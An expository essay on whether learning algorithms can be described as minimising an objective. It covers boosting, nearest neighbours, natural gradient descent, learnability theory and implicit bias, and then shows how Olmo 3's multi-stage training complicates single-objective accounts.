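Temporal-difference learning on a one-way cycle doesn't follow the gradient of any function, but anyone can still write down an objective for it. Take any learner F, training data D and seed r, and define

L(h) = 0 if h = F(D, r), and 1 otherwise

Every learner minimises some objective, since we can define one whose only minimiser is the learner's own output. This construction works for adversarial training, the nearest-neighbour rule and a program that ignores its data and always returns the same answer. But it is useless, because nobody can evaluate the objective without running the learner first.

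An informative objective has a formula that people can fix before they see the data, is simpler than the procedure it replaces, and predicts what the learner will do when one of the learner's parts changes. The squared error in the line-fitting example meets all three conditions. For instance, it correctly predicts that the same learner, restricted to lines through the origin, will return a slope of 25/14, or about 1.79. The trivial objective gives every line through the origin a score of 1, so it cannot predict which one the learner will return.

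Changing the set of hypotheses can also show that a learner isn't minimising any score. Suppose the hypotheses are constant predictions and a learner always returns the middle one. From {1, 2, 3} it returns 2, and from {2, 3, 4} it returns 3. With the data fixed, to make both choices by minimising a score, the learner would need one that ranks 2 above 3 and 3 above 2, which is impossible. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) notes that when the set of hypotheses is finite, a learner whose choices never conflict in this way must be minimising some risk function. That function isn't unique, since any increasing transformation of it gives the same choices.

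When there are infinitely many hypotheses, consistent preferences don't guarantee that a learner can be described as minimising a single real-valued function. For example, a learner might prefer lower training loss and break exact ties in favour of smaller weights. Its preferences never conflict, but with continuous weights no single real-valued function can represent them all.

### Boosting and nearest neighbours

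Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost in the 1990s as a procedure for combining many weak classifiers into a strong one, and it later turned out to have an informative objective. Each round trains a simple classifier on weighted examples, adds it to a weighted vote, and then increases the weights of the examples it got wrong. A classifier with weighted error ε gets a vote of weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

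Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, among others, later showed that these steps lower the exponential loss, which is the average of exp(−y f(x)), where f is the weighted vote and y is +1 or −1. Adding a classifier with weight α multiplies this loss by

(1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α

and setting the derivative in α to zero gives exactly AdaBoost's formula. Suppose the first classifier gets two of ten examples wrong. Then ε = 0.2 and α = 0.69, so the weights of the eight correct examples halve, the weights of the two errors double, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.8. The two errors now carry half of the total weight. If the next classifier gets both right but makes mistakes on two of the others, ε is 0.125 and the loss falls to 0.53.

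This objective is short, and it can be used to predict the effect of changes. An example with a score y f(x) of −3 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a score of 0 under the exponential loss, but only 1.9 times under the log loss, ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))). Boosting with the log loss should therefore be less sensitive to wrong labels. But if some weighted vote classifies every training example correctly, the exponential loss has no minimum, and the result again depends on the optimisation procedure.

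The nearest-neighbour rule can't be rewritten as minimising a score fixed in advance over the predictors that fit the training data. Suppose the data are an input at 0 with label A and an input at 2 with label B. The rule switches from A to B halfway, at 1. If the second input is at 3 instead, it switches at 1.5. Both predictors fit both datasets perfectly, so the score would have to be lower for the switch at 1 with the first dataset and lower for the switch at 1.5 with the second. A score fixed in advance can't do both, and if it were equal for the two predictors, it wouldn't determine which one the rule returns.

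Vapnik's construction from the first section supplies an objective only by using a different function for every input. With one neighbour, that objective contains the rule itself, so replacing the squared error with the absolute error, for example, does not change the prediction. With three neighbours, the choice of error can change it. On the four points from the first section, the neighbours of x = 4 have y-values of 5, 4 and 2, so minimising the squared error predicts their mean, 3.67, and minimising the absolute error predicts their median, 4.

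### Every improving rule as natural gradient descent

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, give a more substantial positive answer for rules that update parameters. They start from a loss and a rule that lowers it, and show that the rule is natural gradient descent on that loss, meaning that its update g has the form

g = −M⁻¹∇L

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector x a positive squared length, xᵀMx. Such a matrix is called a metric. Ordinary gradient descent measures length in the usual way, so its M is the identity matrix. Halving the step size for one parameter, which made the line-fitting update fail the symmetry test in the previous section, corresponds to an M with 1 and 2 on the diagonal.

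Write y for the negative gradient. For small steps, the loss falls when yᵀg, the product of y and the update, is positive. The metric must turn g into y, and Shoji and colleagues construct it as

M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to g. The sum contributes nothing when M acts on g, and the other term gives exactly y.

As an example, take y = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), so the rule changes the second parameter even though its slope is zero. Then yᵀg = 1, and (1, −1) is perpendicular to g. The two terms are matrices with rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and rows (1, −1), (−1, 1). Their sum has rows

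(2, −1)

(−1, 1)

Multiplying by (1, 1) gives (2 − 1, −1 + 1) = (1, 0), as required. The squared length of any vector (a, b) is a² + (a − b)², which is positive unless both entries are zero. Under this metric the step (1, 1) has length 1 and the step (1, 0) has length √2. To first order both steps lower the loss by the same amount, so (1, 1) lowers it more per unit of length and is the direction of steepest descent.

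The theorem also covers rules without a potential. Shoji and colleagues apply it to linear systems with asymmetric matrices, the same kind of system as temporal-difference learning on the one-way cycle. They also apply it to feedback alignment, a proposed model of learning in the brain that sends errors backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. They trained a small network this way on handwritten digits and computed the metric that relates its updates to the true gradient.

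But M is built from the update, so it can't be used to predict the next step. Using (2, −2) instead of (1, −1) in the example gives another valid metric, with rows (5, −4) and (−4, 4), and there are infinitely many others. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between rules. Gradient descent and sign descent both lower the loss in the one-equation example, so both are natural gradient descent on the same loss, even though they reach different solutions.

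Writing a learning rule as gradient descent under some metric does not guarantee that training reaches a minimum. For example, the rule dθ/dt = −θe^(−t) is gradient descent on L = ½θ² with the metric e^t. The loss falls at every moment, but the updates shrink so quickly that θ levels off at about 37% of its starting value instead of approaching the minimum at 0.

The paper does give one quantity that differs between rules, which is the smallest ratio of largest to smallest stretch among all valid metrics. This ratio equals (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|), where ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient. It is 1 for gradient descent, 5.8 for the 45-degree angle in the example, and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. It measures how far a rule departs from ordinary gradient descent, though the angle alone gives the same information.

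The proof covers finite steps on a non-convex loss only if the steps are small enough. For rules that temporarily increase the loss, Shoji and colleagues replace the loss with its average over a period of training. They conjecture that every sequence of updates with overall improvement has this form. They also allow losses that change over time, by treating time as an extra parameter. Taken literally, this extension includes every rule, because the "loss" −t falls whatever the parameters do. Even two players who circle each other forever in the game xy would then count as performing natural gradient descent.

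The paper concludes that its results support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. A weaker, safer conclusion is that, for small steps, a rule that improves some measure has to move partly along that measure's gradient. The natural-gradient form becomes informative when someone specifies the metric independently of the updates, as designers do when they derive it from how strongly each parameter affects the model's predictions.

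### Learning outside the hypothesis space

The negative results concern learners that minimise a stated objective over a stated set. In this part of learning theory, the class H contains the functions that might be the true function. H is learnable if some method can reach any desired accuracy with a number of examples that doesn't depend on the distribution or on which member of H is the true function. In binary classification, a method that minimises the empirical risk over H learns any learnable H with close to the fewest examples possible.

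Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) proved in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* that when there are many labels, a good learner for some hypothesis classes H has to return predictors outside H, even if the correct predictor is guaranteed to be in H. Such a learner can't be described as minimising an objective over H, since that would always return a member of H.

To restate their example, suppose a secret committee contains 500 of 1,000 people. Each training example names a person. The label is the full list of members if that person is on the committee, and "no" otherwise. Each hypothesis in H corresponds to one possible committee of 500.

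A simple learner answers "no" for everyone until an example contains a list. After that it has the full committee and makes no further errors. If members make up more than 10% of the people it will be asked about, the chance that 30 examples include no members is below 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So 30 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 10%, with about 96% confidence, however many people there are.

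But "no for everyone" corresponds to an empty committee, which isn't in H. Suppose the examples come only from the 500 people who aren't members. After seeing 30 different people, all labelled "no", a learner restricted to H has to name a committee of 500 from the other 970. On average, that committee includes 242 of the non-members, so the learner is wrong about 48% of the people it will be asked about. The simple learner makes no errors. As the number of people grows, a learner restricted to H needs proportionally more examples. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz combine committees of unlimited size into one class, which a learner restricted to that class can't learn.

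The simple learner can still be given an objective, and so a three-part description, if we add the empty committee to the search space and prefer it until a list appears. The theorem shows that the set of possible truths can be the wrong set to search. In this family, the number of examples that a restricted learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels, and the learner fails completely only when there are infinitely many labels.

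Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz analyse the one-inclusion algorithm, a general method that fills in one missing label in a list of inputs. Suppose H allows three labellings of two points: 00, 01 and 11. If the learner sees only that the second label is 1, the truth could be 01 or 11, and if it sees only that the first label is 0, the truth could be 00 or 01. A learner that guesses 11 in the first case and 00 in the second always fits the visible label, but it is always wrong when the truth is 01. Guessing 01 in the first case instead makes it wrong at most half the time, whatever the truth is.

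The algorithm chooses all such guesses together to make the worst error rate as low as possible, and the paper proves that the result is within a factor of two of the best achievable. The algorithm does minimise something, but it searches over complete guessing strategies, and its objective isn't a training loss.

### Scores that depend on the test input

The one-inclusion algorithm is complicated and looks little like the methods people use. In *Regularization and Optimal Multiclass Learning*, Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest change to ordinary regularisation that would learn every learnable class. An ordinary regulariser gives each hypothesis one score, ψ(h), whereas a local regulariser gives it a score ψ(h, x) that also depends on the input x. At each x, the learner predicts with the lowest-scoring hypothesis among those with no training errors. This hypothesis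 can change with x, so the combined predictor need not belong to H.

The nearest-neighbour rule is an example of such a learner. Let H contain all functions, let R(h, x) be the distance from x over which h stays constant, and let the score be 1/(1 + R(h, x)). On the four points, a function that fits the data and equals 5 at x = 4 can stay constant as far as x = 2, a distance of 2. A function that fits the data but has any other value at x = 4 must change by x = 3, so the function with the lowest score always predicts 5. This score is fixed before anyone sees the data. The conflict between the switches at 1 and 1.5 disappears because the score no longer ranks whole predictors.

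The full proposal in the 2023 paper also lets the score depend on the training inputs without their labels. With this addition, regularisation learns every learnable class optimally. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) describes a near-optimal learner of this kind, which learns its regulariser in an unsupervised stage before it uses the labels. *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learner knows the distribution of inputs, some optimal learner stays inside H. In the committee example, this learner would choose a committee of people it will never be asked about.

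Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problem*, posed as an open question whether local scores alone are enough. Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi (2025), in *Local Regularizers Are Not Transductive Learners*, showed that they are not, at least when the task is to fill in one missing label in a fixed list. Each hypothesis in their class divides the inputs into two halves and gives each half its own label. The two labels together identify the hypothesis, but the class uses a technique from cryptography so that either label alone gives almost no information about which inputs are in the other half. A successful local regulariser would need preferences that form a cycle, which scores cannot represent.

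Their proof forces an error at the missing input. The result didn't carry over to the usual setting, where new inputs come from a distribution, because that input might hardly ever occur. Jafar and colleagues conjectured that no local regulariser could learn the same class in that setting either. *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, July 2026) gave a different class that is learnable in that setting, but not by any local regulariser.

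Hou's class can be described using sports results. An input is the results of a tournament in which every pair of players meets once and one of them wins. A hypothesis is a pair of players, and its output is the winner of their match. The learner sees tournaments, each labelled with the winner of the match between the same hidden pair, and must predict the label of a new one.

A simple learner again does well. If it has seen two different winners, they are the hidden pair. If it has seen only one, it always predicts that player. Thirty-seven examples are enough for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, however many players there are.

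A local regulariser has to rank all the pairs for each possible tournament before it sees any training data. The data can remove pairs from the ranking but can't reorder the rest. Suppose that in a test tournament A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose also that all the training examples had the same winner, that this player is again the right answer, and that one wrong pair has survived:

| Winner in all the training examples | Hidden pair | Surviving wrong pair | Ranking needed |
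| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A and B | A and C, which outputs C | AB above AC |
| C | A and C | B and C, which outputs B | AC above BC |
| B | B and C | A and B, which outputs A | BC above AB |

No ranking satisfies all three rows, so every local regulariser fails in at least one of these cases. The simple learner gets all of them right by repeating the winner it has seen.

Such cycles are common, since three players in a random tournament form one with probability 1/4. Hou also has to show that wrong pairs survive training. Each example has a one-half chance of removing any given wrong pair that contains the repeated winner. With 1,025 players and ten examples, about one of the 1,023 such pairs survives on average. More examples would remove it, but a larger tournament would add new ones. Hou proves that, for arbitrarily large samples, some number of players and some hidden pair give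 an expected error of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.8%, a small bound that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Hou's theorem depends on its definition of learning. A regulariser learns a class only if every learner that its scores permit succeeds, including one that breaks ties badly. A constant score permits the right answer in every row of the table, but it also permits the wrong one, so the choice would depend on a tie-breaking rule outside the objective, which is the same defect as in the nearest-neighbour example. The theorem also doesn't apply to regularisers that depend on the unlabelled training inputs, so it doesn't contradict the positive result from 2023.

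### Convex problems where low training loss is not enough

In stochastic convex optimisation, the loss on every example is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters with limited slope, and the goal is to minimise the population risk. Convexity removes bad local minima, so one might expect the objective alone to determine what the system learns.

A standard example shows otherwise. Let w be a list of d parameters with length at most 1. Each example z is a list of d independent coin flips, 0 or 1, and the loss is

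f(w; z) = Σ z(k) w(k)²

The population risk is half the squared length of w, so the best choice is w = 0. With 10 examples and 10,000 parameters, each coordinate has a 1/1,024 chance of being 0 in every example, so about ten coordinates never appear in the training loss. Setting one of these to 1 and all other parameters to 0 gives a training loss of zero but a population risk of ½. Minimising the training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low population risk. Adding a small penalty on the length of w fixes the problem, because w = 0 is then the only minimiser.

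Gradient descent started from zero also avoids the bad solutions here, because it never moves. In *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) added terms to the loss that make gradient descent move. In a simplified version, one term makes only the bad coordinates slightly positive, and another then moves them one at a time to about −η, where η is the step size. After T steps, about T bad coordinates have moved, and the true loss is ½η²T. With η = 1/√T, an ordinary choice, the true loss is ½ again.

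Their full construction shows that the excess true loss of gradient descent can be of order η√T + 1/(ηT). To keep both terms below ε, η must be at most ε/√T and at least 1/(εT), which is possible only if T is at least 1/ε⁴. Stochastic gradient descent, using a new example at each step, needs about 1/ε² steps. With 1/ε² training examples and constants left out:

| Target ε | Steps, stochastic | Steps, full gradient | Example gradients, stochastic | Example gradients, full gradient |
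| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | 1 trillion |

Bottou and Bousquet had shown that stochastic methods can do better because each step takes less computation. Here they also need fewer steps. Adding the usual penalty on squared length doesn't remove the gap. With penalty weight λ, the error after T steps can be of order 1/(λ√T) + λ, which is smallest when λ is T^(−1/4), so gradient descent still needs about 1/ε⁴ steps to reach error ε. The penalty ensures that the exact minimiser generalises, but gradient descent benefits only once it gets very close to that minimiser.

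The construction needs more than 10³¹ parameters for 100 examples, and Amir and colleagues left open whether gradient descent could fail with far fewer. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, has since shown that, with common settings, it can fail when there are roughly as many parameters as examples. Amir and colleagues also left open whether another step-size schedule, or another method that uses only gradients of the training loss, could match the stochastic rate. Both results concern worst cases, so they don't show that gradient descent does badly on any particular real problem.

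### Is there always a hidden penalty?

Stochastic gradient descent learns these convex problems without an explicit penalty. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* that it cannot be described as minimising the training loss plus the same implicit penalty on all convex problems. Gradient descent does minimise an implicit penalty for linear models when it finds the solution with the smallest norm.

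The proof uses two losses with shared minimisers. Let f₁(w) = ½(w₂ − 1)². From (0, 0), gradient descent on f₁ goes straight up to (0, 1). Let f₂(w) be half the squared distance from w to the half-line where w₂ = 1 and w₁ ≥ 0, where the squared length of a vector (a, b) is defined as a² + ab + b². At the origin, the slopes of f₂ in w₁ and w₂ are −½ and −1, so gradient descent moves right as well as up. With very small steps, it ends at about (0.19, 1).

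Both end points have zero loss under both functions. If gradient descent always chose the solution with the lowest penalty, neither point could have a higher penalty than the other, so the two penalties would be equal. The two points have different squared lengths, so squared length cannot be the penalty. No other strongly convex penalty works either, because if it were equal at the two points, it would be lower at their midpoint, which also has zero loss. Dauber and colleagues extend the argument to any penalty that satisfies mild conditions, by adjusting and rotating f₂. Stochastic gradient descent behaves in the same way, because each problem has only one example to draw.

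Dauber and colleagues show that even a penalty tailored to the distribution of the data can fail. When there are at least about a tenth as many parameters as examples, they construct a distribution for which no strongly convex penalty works. They then consider penalties of any form and, for another distribution, collect the solutions whose training loss and penalty are both no higher than those of the trained solution. With probability at least 1/10, this set is so varied that choosing from a set like it by training loss could overfit badly on some other convex problem. The penalty alone therefore doesn't explain why the trained solution generalises.

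Because the result refers to "some other convex problem", a penalty combined with facts about the particular problem might still explain generalisation. The paper accepts that some form of bias always exists. It also leaves open whether strongly convex penalties could explain the solutions when there are far fewer parameters than examples.

Stochastic gradient descent still has an objective. With a new example at every step, the standard guarantee is that it comes close to minimising the population risk, which is simple and doesn't depend on the sample. But the result can't be described as the minimiser of a training loss plus a fixed penalty.

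### A formalism without a global objective

*Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) describes supervised learning without assuming that the system as a whole minimises anything. It defines a learner as a set of parameters and three functions. The first computes an output from an input. The second uses an input and a target to update the parameters. The third produces a "request", the input that would have worked better. When two learners are chained, the second learner's request becomes the first learner's target.

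For example, suppose the two-parameter network from the section on hypothesis spaces has w = 1 and v = 2, and is trained on an input of 1 and a target of 3 with a step size of 0.1. The later unit receives 1 and outputs 2, so its error is −1 and it updates v to 2.1. Its request is its input minus the slope of its loss with respect to that input, which is 1 − (−1 × 2) = 3. This request becomes the earlier unit's target. The earlier unit outputs 1, so its error is −2 and it updates w to 1.2. One step of gradient descent on the whole network gives the same values of w and v.

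Gradient descent is only one way to specify the three functions. For a nearest-neighbour learner, the parameters can be the list of stored examples, and the update can add one more. The definition covers this learner without an invented objective, and it can be used to predict what happens when someone replaces one component in a chain. But it includes no score for deciding which of two trained systems is better, and it does not guarantee that an update improves the system.

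## What real training runs add

Most of the examples and theorems so far involve a single run with one objective, one dataset and one procedure. Developers of language models carry out several runs in a row, each starting from weights that earlier runs produced. Between runs, they make choices that don't appear in any loss function.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Allen Institute for AI built a family of models this way. The team released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), so outsiders can follow the whole process. Newer open models are trained in similar stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same six stages and a checkpoint from each, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with separate checkpoints for its post-training stages.

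### The six stages of Olmo 3

The table follows Olmo 3 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Hypothesis space | Data | Objective | Procedure | What the labels miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Transformer reading up to 8,192 tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web pages | Log loss on the next token | Batches of 8 million tokens, peak learning rate 0.0006 | The search that chose the data; a schedule cut short |
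| Midtraining | Same | 100 billion tokens, rich in maths, code and questions | Same | Two runs, learning rate falling from 0.0002 to 0 | Averaging the two results |
| Context extension | Reads up to 65,536 tokens | 100 billion tokens, 34% from long documents | Same | One run, learning rate falling from 0.0002 to 0 | Averaging the last three checkpoints |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Same | 2.25 million example responses | Log loss on the responses | Two passes, at four learning rates | Other models wrote the responses; people chose and merged the results |
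| Preference training | Same | 200,000 pairs of responses | Prefer the better response, relative to the fine-tuned model | One pass, learning rate 0.00000007 | Trying several learning rates and dataset sizes |
| Reinforcement learning | Same, as policies | 104,869 prompts and the model's own responses | Expected reward | 750 steps, 128 prompts each, 8 responses per prompt | Responses from out-of-date policies |

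The first three stages use the same formula but have different effects. Midtraining raised the average score on maths tests from 48.4 to 69.7, and context extension lowered it to 61.4. The team had expected some decline. In shorter trials, a mixture with 66% long documents reduced scores on ordinary tests by 2.5 points, while one with 34% reduced them by 0.8. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that developers mostly use 25–30% long documents for context extension, and that this stage uses 20 to 800 billion tokens.

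Preference training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one pair of responses is

−ln σ(β[a(better) − a(worse)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), β is 5, and a(y) is ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) divided by the number of tokens in y. The reference π_ref is the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. At the first step π equals π_ref, so both a's are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the model and the data. Suppose training then raises the log probability of a better response of 100 tokens by 2, and lowers that of a worse response of 50 tokens by 2. The bracket is 0.02 + 0.04, and the loss falls to 0.55. The result of one stage is thus part of the formula for the next, and two teams with different fine-tuned models can't compare their DPO losses.

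For reinforcement learning, programs check answers to maths problems, run code against test cases and check whether responses follow instructions. Another language model scores responses in general chat. The team started from GRPO but dropped the penalty for diverging from a reference model and the division by the standard deviation. In the idealised case where each answer is either right or wrong, dropping the division changes the objective from 2 arcsin √p back to p.

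After the first release the team continued the run to 2,300 steps and called the result Olmo 3.1. These are the scores on three of its tests:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
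| AlpacaEval (chat, with a model as judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Preference training raised the chat score by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning then removed the whole gain, so no single training objective describes what the sequence achieved.

### What happens during a run

The training data can change what a fixed loss formula rewards. For midtraining, the team rearranged half of its general code documents so that the middle section came last. The same log loss then rewarded filling a gap using the text on both sides. A model trained on a trial mixture without code scored 0.1 on gap-filling tests, compared with 31.7 for the final mixture.

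The loss that a program computes can also differ from the one its settings describe. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a midtraining run for a small OLMo 2 model. The loss included a term that discourages very large raw output scores. The run gave this term a weight of 0.0001, ten times the configured value of 0.00001.

The next step of training depends on the optimiser's state as well as the weights. That run also loaded AdamW's running averages from the end of pretraining, and the context-extension runs in *ArchSpace* (2026) likewise restore the optimiser's state before starting a new learning-rate schedule. Suppose training has just moved a model's only parameter, t, from 0.5 to 0.75, and the next stage uses the loss ½t² with step size 0.5. With the same starting weight and loss, the first step moves t to 0.375 without momentum, but to 0.6 if the optimiser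 also carries over nine tenths of the previous movement.

The schedule a team runs can also differ from the one it planned. The Olmo 3 team planned the smaller model's learning rate for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half of the schedule to reach 5.93 trillion. It stopped training the larger model at 5.5 trillion tokens instead of 5.93 trillion. The learning rate also affects how well a model seems to perform partway through training, so a raw checkpoint is a poor guide to progress. To monitor the larger model, the team averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart.

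Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit, which is 1 for Olmo 3. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the loss has a slope of 3 on half of the batches and −1 on the other half. The average slope is 1, so gradient descent would lower the parameter. Clipping reduces the 3 to 1 and leaves the −1 unchanged, so the updates cancel on average. Clipped training can therefore settle at a point where the slope of the stated loss is not zero.

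Computers also round numbers. Olmo 3 trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1, so a small update to a large weight can have no effect unless the system keeps a more precise copy of the weight.

In reinforcement learning, rounding affects how the policy is defined. One program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and they give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. The team corrects for this by multiplying each token's loss by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's, up to a limit of 2. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the generating program gives it 0.1, the full correction would be 3, so the limit leaves part of the error uncorrected.

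Generation is also slow. The part of the system that updates the weights spends 75% of its time waiting for responses, so generation continues while the weights change, and a batch can be up to eight updates out of date. The generating program also loads new weights partway through a response, so the beginning and end may come from different policies. This departs from the theory of policy gradients, which assumes samples from one known policy. Ettinger and colleagues report that loading weights this way made generation up to four times faster without hurting accuracy.

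Runs sometimes fail and start again. The larger Olmo 3 model's first three stages took 47 days, including time lost to crashes. A crash need not affect the result, since the program can resume from a saved state, but restarting after a sudden jump in the loss usually involves a decision. When Google trained PaLM in 2022, the developers dealt with such jumps by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipping 200 to 500 batches. The same batches caused no jump when training reached them from a different checkpoint, so bad data alone couldn't explain the jumps. The actual procedure therefore included a rule that isn't part of the optimiser's formula, for skipping data in response to the loss.

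### Choices between runs

Before pretraining, developers have to decide how much of each kind of text to include. The Olmo 3 team trained many 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each, all with different mixtures. It used the results to fit formulas that predict the loss on each test task from the mixture's proportions, then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss, subject to limits on repetition. In a check with billion-parameter models, the chosen mixture of web topics improved the average loss but made 13 of 54 tasks worse. "Population risk" here means the average loss over a population of texts that the developers designed, partly by optimising test results.

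Merging checkpoints is harder to fit into the description, because it follows no gradient. Averaging the parameters of two networks that compute the same function can produce a different function. In the two-parameter network v · max(0, wx), the settings (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) both compute 2x for positive x, but their average, (2.5, 1.25), computes 3.125x. Merging worked much better for the larger Olmo 3 model, where the two midtraining runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on maths and the merged model scored 69.7. A likely reason, which Pascanu and colleagues mention, is that minima often lie in connected regions where a mixture of two minima is nearly a minimum too. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so they had a good chance of staying in one such region. Merging brought no similar gain in early trials with the smaller model, and the team used a single run.

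Other companies' models also shaped Olmo 3. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote many of the responses for supervised fine-tuning. The response pairs for preference training came from a large and a very small version of Qwen 3, on the assumption that the large one usually answers better. Learning from another model's output is called distillation. A model that learned perfectly from this data would reproduce the other models' filtered responses, so its behaviour depends on objectives and data from training runs that its developers never saw.

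The same responses can help or harm a model depending on the training objective. A development version of the smaller model averaged 70.3 on ten tests after fine-tuning. Training it further to imitate the large Qwen model's responses lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on those responses, paired with the small model's worse ones, raised it to 72.9. The team suspects that the large Qwen model's responses were weaker than the data the model had already imitated, but that the contrast within each pair was still informative.

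The team also directly judged candidate models' answers to a fixed set of questions, in what it calls "vibe tests", and used these judgements alongside benchmark scores to pick checkpoints. For the version that answers without showing its reasoning, it removed chat examples in which the two responses differed by more than 100 tokens. This shortened answers and lowered some maths scores after preference training, but the team kept the change because it preferred the shorter answers.

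### Why the order matters

Suppose training consists of four steps of gradient descent on one parameter t, starting from 0 with step size 0.5. Stage A uses the loss ½t², which is lowest at 0, and stage B uses ½(t − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Each step on A halves t, and each step on B halves the distance from t to 1.

| Steps | t after each step |
| --- | --- |
| A, A, B, B | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.75 |
| B, B, A, A | 0.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.1875 |
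| A, B, A, B | 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 |
| Average of A and B at every step | 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, 0.469 |

The sum of the two losses is lowest at 0.5. Only the run in the last row approaches this value steadily, and it would get arbitrarily close if it continued long enough. The other runs also use the two losses equally often, but their results depend on which loss came last. With 20 steps per stage, training ends within a millionth of the last stage's minimum, so the earlier stage has almost no effect on the result.

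The order of two training stages makes little difference when both are short and use small steps. After one step of each, the results of the two orders differ by the square of the step size, which is 0.25 for the step size of 0.5 used here but only 0.0001 for a step size of 0.01.

Each of these losses has a single minimum, so a long enough final stage always reaches its own minimum, regardless of the earlier stages. In a large network, many solutions may fit the final stage's objective about equally well, and earlier stages can influence which one training reaches. Olmo 3 offers some evidence of this. A small model trained to give direct answers had an average score of 47.8 with earlier training on written-out reasoning and 44.5 without it, even though the finished model no longer wrote out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning also gave a higher average score after preference training (74.1)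 than directly after fine-tuning (71.9).

Both comparisons add a training stage instead of swapping two, so they can't separate the effect of order from that of extra training. Developers also use different orders. According to Ettinger and colleagues, they extended the context window before midtraining for Llama 3.1, after midtraining for Qwen 2.5 and 3, and after supervised fine-tuning for GLM 4.5.

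### A sequence of descriptions, or one search over recipes

One repair gives each stage its own hypothesis space, objective and procedure, and starts it from the state in which the last one ended:

sₖ = Aₖ(sₖ₋₁; Hₖ, Lₖ, Dₖ)

The state s has to include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. This version explains the order example exactly, allows the DPO loss to contain the fine-tuned model, and matches how people document models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) uses disclosure criteria under which developers should list every stage and describe its learning objective. A statement of intent, such as making the model less harmful, is enough to meet the criteria without a formula, so a reader could learn the purpose of every stage without being able to write down any Lₖ.

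The boundaries between stages are not always clear. A change of dataset is an obvious boundary, but an extended schedule or a skipped batch is not, and in reinforcement learning the function being maximised can change with every batch. If each change starts a new stage, there may be as many stages as steps, and the description is no shorter than the training log. Merged models don't fit a single sequence either, because an averaged model has two or more predecessors. Above all, the sequence doesn't explain why the developers chose its stages.

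The alternative treats the whole project as one large learner. Its hypotheses are complete training recipes, its objective is the resulting model's score on a set of evaluations, and its procedure is the developers' trial and error. This explains why the team mixed its data in particular proportions and merged some checkpoints but not others. For midtraining alone, the team considered 25 sources of maths data in 80 short trial runs and tested five full mixtures in turn.

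An outer search of this kind needs a single score, and the choice of weights can decide the winner. Three midtraining mixtures had these results on six groups of tests:

| Mixture | Three groups of knowledge and reading tests | Three groups of maths and code tests | All groups equal | Maths and code count double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly questions and web text | 72.3 | 13.2 | 42.7 | 32.9 |
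| Mostly maths, code and reasoning | 66.0 | 44.7 | 55.4 | 51.8 |
| Final mixture | 72.3 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 50.8 |

The team chose the final mixture for its balance. With equal weights it wins by less than a point, and with double weight on maths and code it loses by one point. The vibe tests don't produce scores, so they can't be weighted unless someone first invents a scale.

Scores can also be misleading. When the team put special markers for chat turns into some trial data, the score on a set of school maths problems fell from 49.4 to 0. The model had begun to print the markers in its answers, which mostly prevented the scoring program from finding the result. An automatic search would have counted that as a total loss of ability. The team also guarded against overfitting to the tests by leaving four benchmarks unused until release.

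The outer search is also far less thorough than the inner one. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for every recipe would be too expensive, so the team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the larger one. It was therefore optimising the scores of smaller models and hoping that the recipes would rank the same way at the larger size.

AI agents now do some of this outer work. An agent that decides when to stop a run is part of the outer procedure and also the product of an earlier search. As a result, the outer procedure changes from one generation of models to the next, so a description that treats it as fixed goes out of date.

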